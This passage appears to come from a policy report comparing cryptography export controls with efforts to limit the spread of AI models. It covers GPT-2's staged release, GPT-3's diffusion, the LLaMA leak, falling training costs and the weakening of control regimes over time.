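GCHQ kept its secret until December 1997, twenty years after the technology became public. GCHQ's lead was between three and six and a half years, and some of that wasn't due to secrecy, since Merkle had the idea less than five years after Ellis but his professor and a referee delayed it. GCHQ also gained little from being first, because it couldn't afford to use the method. Secrecy also kept the method from the Soviet Union, but it would hardly have been cheaper to use on Soviet computers. Secrecy may even have slowed the British down. GCHQ needed nearly four years to get from the general idea to a practical way of encrypting messages, whereas academics needed ten months once the idea was public and any mathematician could try.

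The American academics rediscovered public-key cryptography without the advantages of the Soviet bomb programme, which had spies and, after Hiroshima, proof that a bomb was possible. They had the same problem as GCHQ, because computer networks were making key distribution difficult for businesses too, and they had access to the same mathematics. A project can keep its own papers secret, but secrecy cannot prevent independent discovery by people who have the same problem and the tools to solve it.

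It is hard to say how often this happens. Diffie and Hellman mention that four amateurs separately invented the rotor machine, the best-known cipher device of the twentieth century. But Ellis explains that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when there is no more benefit in keeping it, so any methods that outsiders never found are probably still secret.

### PGP and the export controls

Once the mathematics was public, the US government could still control products. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that better commercial encryption would make foreign messages harder to read, and that the agency's technical advantage would shrink as others discovered and spread the ideas. Until 1996 American law classed cryptographic tools as munitions, so a company needed a licence to sell them abroad. The company that sold RSA could supply its best products only to American customers.

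Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that made strong encryption available to anyone with a personal computer. In 1991 the US Senate was considering a resolution that, had it become binding law, would have forced manufacturers to build in a way for the government to read encrypted messages. Zimmermann says in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he gave PGP away that June so that it would spread before strong encryption became illegal. It soon spread around the world. The US Customs Service investigated him for three years on suspicion of breaking the export rules, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

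Zimmermann's supporters found a gap in the rules for printed code. In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could recognise. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from the controls, but got no answer. The government had accepted that the code printed in a different book on cryptography was in the public domain. But when another American, Philip Karn, applied to export essentially the same code as in that book on a floppy disk, the government ruled that the disk was a defence article. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that in 1997 activists took the next version of PGP to Norway as twelve volumes with 6,000 pages of code and began scanning them. An apparently illegal copy was already on a Dutch server, but the activists wanted to stay within the law.

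In 1993 the government tried to offer strong encryption that it could still decrypt. The NSA developed the Clipper chip for telephones, and the government would have had access to a copy of each chip's key. This arrangement, known as key escrow, would have let police and intelligence agencies listen to calls when they had legal authority. Critics objected to the threat to privacy, the security risk of storing so many keys and the cost to American business. Clipper had failed by 1996. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes the evidence against any key escrow scheme as overwhelming by 1997.

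Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, also challenged the export rules in court after the government told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish an encryption program online. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech, and then that the controls on it violated the First Amendment. The government moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules, but on 30 December it announced that source code was exempt only when printed on paper. A critic complained to Congress in a *Prepared Statement* that the same code on a disk still needed a licence.

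The government gave up most of these controls on 14 January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the new rules as the result of a long struggle with the computer industry, which regarded them as a victory. The court rulings and the government's inability to stop PGP presumably helped, but the industry had the most money at stake. Its foreign customers wanted secure products, and online commerce couldn't grow without them.

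### What the controls achieved

As PGP showed, the export controls were nearly useless against someone determined to have strong encryption, but they had much more effect on ordinary software. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market products only with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. From the end of 1996, companies could export products with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values, if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover the keys.

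The export limits also affected Americans, although no law stopped them from using strong encryption at home. Selling one weak version everywhere was simpler than maintaining two, and a strong product was little use for communicating with someone who had a weak one. In 2015, after the limits had ended, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites and browsers use the short keys once meant for export.

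The amount of intelligence the controls preserved is unknown, because the agencies that benefited don't publish the results. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the conflict as one between signals intelligence and the security needs of American business. The agencies probably gained something, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and weak standard encryption makes it easier to read messages in bulk. The same controls would do little against a danger that comes from a few determined users, since a criminal who wanted PGP in 1992 could get it for free.

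### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cocks needed one evening and Merkle a few days, and neither needed expensive equipment. A student with the right idea about AI still can't train a frontier model, because that takes a great deal of computing power. So this case is weak evidence that any competent group will soon reproduce such a model, but better evidence that rivals will rediscover the methods behind it. Those methods, like the cryptographic ones, are information, and developers everywhere are working on the same problems, often with the same published research. They also have an advantage over the academics of the 1970s, who didn't know that GCHQ had succeeded. An AI company usually announces what its new model can do, so its rivals know that the result is possible.

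People can copy a trained model as easily as they copied PGP. The US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such controls can stop a company from offering a model to foreigners, but they can't recall a file that people abroad have already downloaded. Running a large model takes more hardware than encrypting an email, so the copies are useful to fewer people at first. They also lose some competitive value as newer models appear, whereas encryption that nobody can break stays good enough.

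## GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA: the first attempts to hold back a language model

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI and Meta tried to limit who could obtain three language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI restricted GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Meta restricted LLaMA. Anyone can now download far better models, but these attempts are still worth studying because enough time has passed to know who got round each restriction, what it cost them, how long it took, and whether the feared harm followed.

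### GPT-2: a release in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of eight million web pages. Given an opening line, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI decided not to release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), but published a research paper and a version with 124 million parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried OpenAI's researchers: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing emails.

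OpenAI did not expect to keep the technology to itself, and acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce and publish the results. It hoped that few would do so at first, and that people would use the time to discuss the implications of such models. It then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

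By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size version. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models, published theirs. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and hardly had to change its settings. OpenAI had kept its training text private but had explained that it collected web pages whose links Reddit users had voted up. The students collected their text the same way. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

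They argued that many others could do what they had done, and that researchers needed large models to learn to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face and the Grover team also held back their largest models for a time. This restraint could not keep a full-size model from the public once one group had published one. Szilard's 1939 pact had failed for a similar reason, because a single laboratory refused to join.

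OpenAI spent the nine months looking for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how its researchers watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage in February, but those people showed little technical understanding, and nobody seemed to be writing the necessary code. The researchers warned that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

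OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of specialised texts) to write propaganda for four extremist positions. But readers in a Cornell survey found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already released in August, rating it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

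### GPT-3: seven months for a rival, two years for everyone else

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never released the weights. From June, approved customers could use the model through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply. The decision to offer an API instead of the weights was both commercial and cautious. OpenAI (2020) said that selling access would pay for research, that few organisations could run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model.

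Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours in 2022 studying how long others took to match GPT-3, and published the results in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. The answer depends on whether one measures the time until a rival had such a model or the time until outsiders could get one.

| Milestone | Model | Date | Time after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First better model, which its developer kept private | Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2020 | 7 months |
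| First equivalent whose weights outside researchers could obtain | OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 23 months |
| First comparable model that anyone could download | BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | About 25 months |

DeepMind built Gopher quickly but gave nobody outside the company access to it. Meta built OPT-175B as a copy of GPT-3. It was about two percentage points less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, which Cottier counts as just close enough. Meta gave the weights only to researchers, under a noncommercial licence, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The AI company Hugging Face started the open collaboration that built BLOOM, with computing time from French state agencies. As late as November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

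He was also 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind built in the first two years came from a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with academics or a state. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 with free computing from a cloud company, but by February 2022 it had only produced a weaker model with 20 billion parameters. So several rivals built such models within two years, but not every competent group could.

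Computing power was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that the final training run of GPT-3 cost $12 million, and that all the computing for the project, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million. His 90% range for the second figure is $15 million to $130 million. His estimates for OPT-175B are $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million for all the computing. Meta had newer chips that were up to six times as efficient, and other developers had by then published useful methods and software.

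The second obstacle was skill, though a larger computing budget could partly make up for a lack of it. Cottier estimates that with $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because that budget would have allowed almost no failed runs. With $10 million, about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models could have done so.

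Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped the followers up the most, followed by donated computing and free software for training large models. The lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. Technical details helped less. Cottier thinks publishing a model's exact settings saves someone who copies it about 8% of the computing cost.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they didn't know how well making language models much larger would work until GPT-3 succeeded. The bombing of Hiroshima had similarly shown other governments that an atomic bomb could work. OpenAI kept the weights secret but published the result that made its strongest rivals want to build their own models. Complete secrecy might not have gained OpenAI much time, though. Cottier guesses that without the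 relevant papers, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a range of one to eighteen.

Many of these figures are rough guesses, and they all come from one family of models. Cottier also left out leaks and espionage, since neither seemed to have played a part so far. He finished the study in December 2022, three months before LLaMA's weights leaked.

### LLaMA: a leak within about a week

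Meta announced LLaMA in late February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Meta would not discuss where the copy came from. A Meta manager confirmed that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which suggests that nobody had to break into the company's computers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, twelve days after its developer first offered it as a service.

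The leaked files were of little use to an ordinary person. Meta had not fine-tuned LLaMA for conversation, and the largest version needed more hardware than most people own. But the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single data-centre chip, which anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour, and by Meta's account it outperformed GPT-3 on many tests. People with some technical skill could therefore run a model roughly equal to GPT-3 without anyone's permission, 33 months after OpenAI had described GPT-3. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* reports that by 13 March programmers had already compressed the smallest version enough to run it, very slowly, on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card.

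That same day a Stanford team published Alpaca, the $600 imitation of an OpenAI model (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

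The test was small, Alpaca's own makers judged the results, and Alpaca made up facts more often than the OpenAI model did. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who worked on the project, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance probably came from LLaMA. The Stanford team worked under Meta's research licence, but they published their data and training method, which anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could use.

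The team soon closed Alpaca's public demonstration because of hosting costs and weak content filters. They could do that because it ran on computers they controlled. Meta could not do the same with LLaMA. The leaked copy spread as a torrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central computer to shut down. Every copy works as well as the original and runs without contact with Meta, which cannot monitor it, correct it or switch it off. Users can also fine-tune away the developer's safeguards.

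The law can stop a company from openly selling a product based on leaked weights, but it is much harder to enforce against anonymous users. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted that a successful ban on selling imitations like Alpaca would only move them to file-sharing networks, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*.

A company that sells access to a model can withdraw that access from people who misuse it. OpenAI and Microsoft found that hackers working for several states were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their attacks, and disrupted their operations. OpenAI (2024) pointed out that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines.

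### Failure or useful delay

The three episodes look like failures. Two Brown students matched GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, a competitor overtook GPT-3 within a year, and Meta lost control of LLaMA almost at once. Withholding GPT-2 may even have backfired, since it attracted publicity and gave the students a reason to show that they could copy it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) notes that some researchers had dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open release, a remark that Fortune (2025) connects with the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

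The fair comparison is with publishing the weights on the first day, not with permanent control, because OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2. By that measure, OpenAI delayed public access to a full-size GPT-2 by six months and to a model like GPT-3 by about two years. Gopher did not shorten the second delay, because DeepMind withheld it too. Meta's restrictions on LLaMA, by contrast, hardly delayed public access at all.

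The delays did some harm, though it seems to have been modest. Taori and colleagues complain that academics found it hard to study models like OpenAI's because they could not get access to anything comparable. OpenAI gave four research partners access to GPT-2, but only after long negotiations over legal agreements. Most people who only wanted to use GPT-3 could eventually pay for access.

GPT-2 was copied after six months and GPT-3 after two years, mostly because GPT-3 cost more to reproduce. Copying GPT-2 took $50,000 of computing, which a sponsor was willing to donate to students, whereas copying GPT-3 took millions. Cottier concludes that spread is much easier to limit when training is very expensive and nobody has published the weights. GPT-3 met both conditions for two years. LLaMA was also expensive to train, but Meta gave the weights to many people, any one of whom could publish them.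 GPT-3's two years may be hard to repeat, now that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by months.

The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. During the nine months that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, it built a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's text, but judged that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. Its partners learned something about persuasion and propaganda, and a few other laboratories copied the staged release. These benefits were modest, but there was also not much harm to prevent.

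### The harms that mostly did not appear

The wave of machine-written disinformation that OpenAI worried about in 2019 did not follow the release of GPT-2. In March 2023 the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, wrote that there did not seem to be any documented cases of malicious use of language models. They did not count cheating by students or websites full of AI spam, which they did not consider malicious. They were also writing within days of the LLaMA leak, too early to know what people would do with the model.

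The most likely explanation is that the early models were not good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI's researchers needed a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2, which sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Solaiman and colleagues found that it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently, so it would have saved a propagandist or spammer little work.

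If that is right, the lack of harm from GPT-2 is very weak evidence about a model that can do skilled work unaided. GPT-2, which people sometimes cite as proof that developers' warnings are hype, does show that OpenAI's researchers could not predict misuse well from what a model could do. That is a reason to doubt confident forecasts, including forecasts that a stronger model will be safe to release. By 2024 OpenAI had caught state hackers using much more capable models, though early enough to intervene.

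The record of misuse is also less complete for open models. OpenAI could identify those hackers because they were using its service. It looked for misuse of GPT-2 mostly on public forums, and neither OpenAI nor Meta would have a record of what someone did with a downloaded copy on a private computer.

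## How falling costs let more actors reproduce a capability

For two years, hardly anyone could afford to build a model equal to GPT-3. This protection weakens over time because the cost of reproducing a capability falls every year after one developer has shown that it is possible. More actors can then afford to reproduce it, even if nobody leaks, steals or gives away a model.

### Why the second copy is cheaper

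Part of the saving comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year since 2023. Better algorithms and cleaner training data save more by reducing the calculations needed to reach the same result. Followers also learn which methods work and can skip some of the leader's failed experiments. They also know that the capability is achievable, which was the most useful lesson of both Hiroshima and GPT-3. Most published estimates of falling costs cover only computing, so they leave out followers' savings from fewer failed runs and lower risk.

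The cost of matching an existing AI system can fall sharply within a few years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic said it could match that model for a tenth of the price. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later beat GPT-2's score in three hours on eight newer chips, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

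The cost of the photograph classifier fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, the cost of GPT-3 by 3.2 and the cost of GPT-2 by 2.5. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and for Meta's copy of it 23 months later imply a factor of roughly 3, so the same result costs about a third as much each year as it did the year before. Chips account for a good part of this decline. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of a calculation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024.

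### How fast the computing requirement falls

Researchers also try to measure software progress separately. This is the yearly reduction, due to better algorithms and data, in the computing a developer needs to reach a given capability. They usually pick a level of capability and track how quickly the smallest amount of computing used to reach it falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

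Other estimates vary just as widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though Epoch AI gives the author's overall guess as 20. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of 3 to 4 a year, but one of them is for the cost of running models, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

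The figures vary so much because developers rarely publish how much computing they used, which leaves only a handful of models to compare at each level of capability. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and got similar performance from about a fifth of the computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against extrapolating from that pair, which would imply that the computing needed falls by an absurd factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

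If software improves by a factor of 10 a year and chips by 1.49, training costs fall by a factor of about 15 a year, five times the factor seen in actual training bills. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain some of the difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing used to train the larger one. A follower saves money this way only if somebody has already trained the stronger model and the follower can get its outputs. The usual estimates leave out the cost of training the stronger model.

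Scale may explain more of the measured gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same result at a small scale, and 26 times less at thirty times that scale. They conclude that the switch to the transformer, together with a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. On this view, the gains came largely from using a few good ideas on ever larger computers. The conclusion is far from certain because it depends on extrapolating to training runs 100,000 times larger than any in the experiments.

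If algorithmic progress depends on scale, small actors gain less from it than large ones do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* very roughly estimates that algorithms improve half as fast for someone whose computing stays fixed at a low level. Costs would also fall more slowly if the leaders stopped enlarging their training runs. For a small group that trains a model from scratch, it seems safer to guess that costs fall by a factor of about 3 a year. A factor of 10 is plausible for a well-equipped follower that can distil from a stronger model.

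### The separate cost of running a model

All these figures are for training. Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The cost of training therefore limits who can reproduce a model. Once people have a copy, however they got it, what they can do with it is limited by the cost of running it.

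Running costs are also falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for the rest. Costs fall more slowly for someone who runs a stolen or downloaded model on their own chips, because they don't benefit from that competition.

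### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training might seem to bring followers closer to the leader. Pilz and colleagues show why it need not. In their model, a developer invests i dollars in computing. Hardware converts the money into a number of calculations, f_h(i), and algorithms convert the calculations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which is the performance effect. The leader benefits from these improvements too, and if all actors share them equally, whoever spends the most reaches each new capability first.

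In practice, the leaders also spend more every year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Large developers can also keep some discoveries secret, which makes the performance effect stronger for them than for their followers.

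Followers catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more can no longer produce a meaningful lead. Distillation also favours followers, because it makes an existing level of capability cheaper to reach but doesn't take anyone past the best model available to learn from. But a slight lead can be very valuable in a direct contest such as financial trading, and a former leader may keep its customers after rivals have matched its model.

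The two effects mean that a large developer will probably encounter each dangerous capability first and that many others will have it later. The leader's growing advantage does not prevent this, and it may not always help with defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker, so even a much better model might not protect anyone from attacks that use a worse one.

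### How long a smaller actor has to wait

Simple arithmetic turns these rates into dates. Suppose that reproducing a capability costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is C/rᵗ, and an actor with a budget of B can afford it when that equals B, so

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that reproducing a capability costs $1 billion today (C), an actor can spend $10 million (B), and the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year (r). The actor must then wait about 4.2 years. A government control that doubled the actor's costs, for example by forcing it to buy chips from smugglers, would add ln 2/ln 3 of a year, or about 7.6 months. If the government instead slowed the yearly fall in costs from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, the total wait would be about 6.6 years.

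The wait depends heavily on the rate of software progress, which is the least certain number. The table uses the same two budgets and an assumed chip improvement of 49% a year.

| Software progress (factor a year) | Total fall in cost (factor a year) | Wait for the $10 million actor | Extra time if a control doubles the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 years | 5.6 months |
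| 10 | 15 | 1.7 years | 3.1 months |
| 50 | 75 | 1.1 years | 1.9 months |

Doubling the cost delays every actor by the same amount, whether it has $10 million or $500 million, but slowing the fall in costs delays poorer actors more. If the cost halves each year instead of falling to a third, an actor that needs it to fall to a hundredth of its current level waits almost two and a half years longer, while one that needs it to fall to a quarter waits only nine months longer. Controls that slow the fall in costs are therefore much more effective against small groups than against a rival state.

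A slower fall in costs is also harder to impose. A government that cuts an actor off from newer chips removes only the part of the fall that comes from better hardware. If software progress cuts costs threefold each year, that lengthens the wait from 3.1 years to 4.2. The rest of the fall comes from research, which people do in many countries and often publish. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. He suggests that they could keep track of the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. But he concedes that researchers could move to uncooperative states, and that such rules would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

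The formula gives the date on which an actor could afford the computing, which may be well before the actor has the skill to use it. Growing budgets may also bring the date forward. If the actor in the example doubled its spending every year, it would wait 2.6 years instead of 4.2. Meanwhile, a leader that still spent $1 billion could put a hundred times as much computing into its newest model as an actor that still had $10 million. If the leader's spending kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, it would reach $190 billion for a single training run after 4.2 years, so this growth can hardly continue for long.

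### Sytsma's model of a failing regime

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Tobias Sytsma, 2026) extends this reasoning from one actor to a whole system of controls. The report, from the research institute RAND, covers rules meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy actors.

Actors have a reason to acquire a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs to get. As the cost falls, more actors have this reason. The regime will tolerate access for only some of them, so somebody must watch or stop a growing number of others. This enforcement burden can eventually exceed what the regime can sustain, so controls can weaken even when governments leave the policy unchanged.

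In simple notation, which is not Sytsma's, let N be the number of actors for whom the capability is worth its cost, T the number whose access the regime tolerates, and K the largest burden it can carry. If E is the burden of enforcing the rules against a given number of actors, the regime fails when

E(N − T) > K.

Sytsma concludes that the regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The steps of the argument suggest these three: costs fall far enough to keep bringing in new actors, the regime keeps tolerating fewer actors than want the capability, and enforcement comes to require more resources than the regime has. On this reading, governments would have the most influence over the last two, since they decide whom to tolerate and how to enforce the rules, while no government controls the worldwide progress that makes AI cheaper.

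Export controls and restrictions on renting cloud computers make a capability more expensive, but they deter an actor only if the increase pushes the cost above what the capability is worth to it. Suppose a capability costs $100 million and a control doubles that. The control deters only actors that value the capability at between $100 million and $200 million, since anyone who values it more will still buy it and the rest would not have bought it anyway. If the cost then falls by a factor of 3 a year, it will be back to $100 million after 7.6 months, and all the deterred actors will find the capability worth buying again.

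Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Another illustrative calculation assumes that the number of actors to be watched triples every year and that the regime can carry ten times its present burden. The regime fails after 2.1 years if the burden grows in proportion to the number of actors, but lasts 4.2 years if it grows only with the square root of that number. Checking every buyer of advanced chips is closer to the first case. Inspecting the few factories that make the chips is closer to the second, because the number of factories doesn't rise with the number of buyers.

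The burden of monitoring may also rise in jumps. Barnett considers an agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of computing. As algorithms improve, governments must lower the limit and monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. If somebody trains a dangerous model anyway, governments must monitor every cluster that could run it, and those clusters may have only a few chips each. He thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

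Sytsma expects controls to give governments a limited period to prepare, and wants them to use it to build defences, especially by controlling the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability. For a biological weapon, these might be DNA and laboratory equipment, which could stay scarce after the models have become common.

### Where the assumptions might fail

The cost of reproducing a capability falls unevenly. Epoch AI notes that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The drop in cost is much larger when someone releases or leaks a model's weights, as happened with LLaMA, because others then only have to pay to run the model.

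A smooth model can't represent a shock that affects every actor at once, such as a leak of the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) instead gives each actor its own fixed chance, per unit of time, of acquiring a withheld capability. The paper acknowledges that this also rules out shared shocks, and that its actors neither learn from one another nor compete for scarce inputs. It proposes that later models treat leaks, theft, independent development and foreign releases as separate routes, each with its own likelihood. Smooth models are therefore best at estimating how long a capability stays out of reach if every holder keeps its weights secret, and they will tend to overestimate that time if even one holder might fail to.

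The assumption that actors weigh value against cost fits companies and most states fairly well. This favours control, because falling costs give actors that aren't in a hurry a reason to wait. If costs fall by a factor of 3 a year, waiting a year saves two thirds of the price. Commercial buyers may also lose interest in an old capability as better ones appear, so the number that want it may grow more slowly than the number that can afford it.

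Neither point is much reason to worry less about people who want to do harm, since an old model can still serve their purpose. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that some would-be attackers lack expertise rather than computing power, so cheaper computing alone would not help them. But a language model could supply part of that expertise by explaining research that a layperson can't follow, without the risk of exposure that comes with approaching a human expert. Such attackers also don't need to train a model from scratch, since they can alter an open-weight one.

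The dangerous level of capability can also change. If software companies repair the flaws that today's models can find, an attacker will need a better model next year. Suppose improving defences raise the cost of a sufficiently capable model by a factor of 1.5 a year, while progress lowers the cost of any given model by a factor of 3 a year. The cost of doing harm then falls by a factor of only 2 a year, and the $10 million actor waits 6.6 years instead of 4.2. If defences improved as fast as costs fell, the actor would never be able to afford a sufficiently capable model. An adaptation buffer, the period in which society can prepare before a capability becomes widely available, is valuable mainly because it gives defences time to improve. The dangerous level can also fall if people find better ways of using models that are already in circulation.

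### Capabilities that are expensive to use

The newest capabilities may not become cheap to use at all. Many recent models do better when they work longer on a problem, which takes more computing. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the recent progress on advanced tests has been possible only with models that cost more to run. A group might therefore obtain a model's weights but lack the money to run it for the thousands of hours that make it dangerous. Barnett accepts that such dangerous uses might be feasible only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring under the agreement he describes.

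The objection is sound for a capability that has just appeared, but it weakens as prices fall at the rates given in the same paper. If a harmful project needs $1 million of computing today, and the cost of running a model with the same capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a group with $10,000 could afford the project in two to three years. The group would wait longer if it had to use its own chips, because those costs fall more slowly.

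High running costs also restrain some harms much more than others. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies must pay for computing with each attack, but someone who needs a single weapon design pays only once and can then share it with people who have no model.

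## Theft of model weights and secrets

A small group may have to wait years for costs to fall before it can train its own version of a leading model, but stealing the model would avoid that wait. Even a project that publishes nothing keeps its weights on computers that its staff use every day, and people who know its methods may leave. Nobody has publicly proved that an intruder took a frontier model's weights from a leading AI company, but the companies' defences would probably not stop a capable state.

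### What a thief would gain

GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million to train, and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million, according to RAND (2024). The results of all the spending on computing, data and research are stored in one set of files, the model's weights. Someone who copied them would pay only to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

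How much a rival would gain from stealing a model depends on what it already has. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models on sale, so a rival that stole one of those would have gained only about four months over downloading an open-weight model for free. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself has more to lose. Criminals may steal a model for reasons that have nothing to do with gaining a lead.

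### RAND's five security levels

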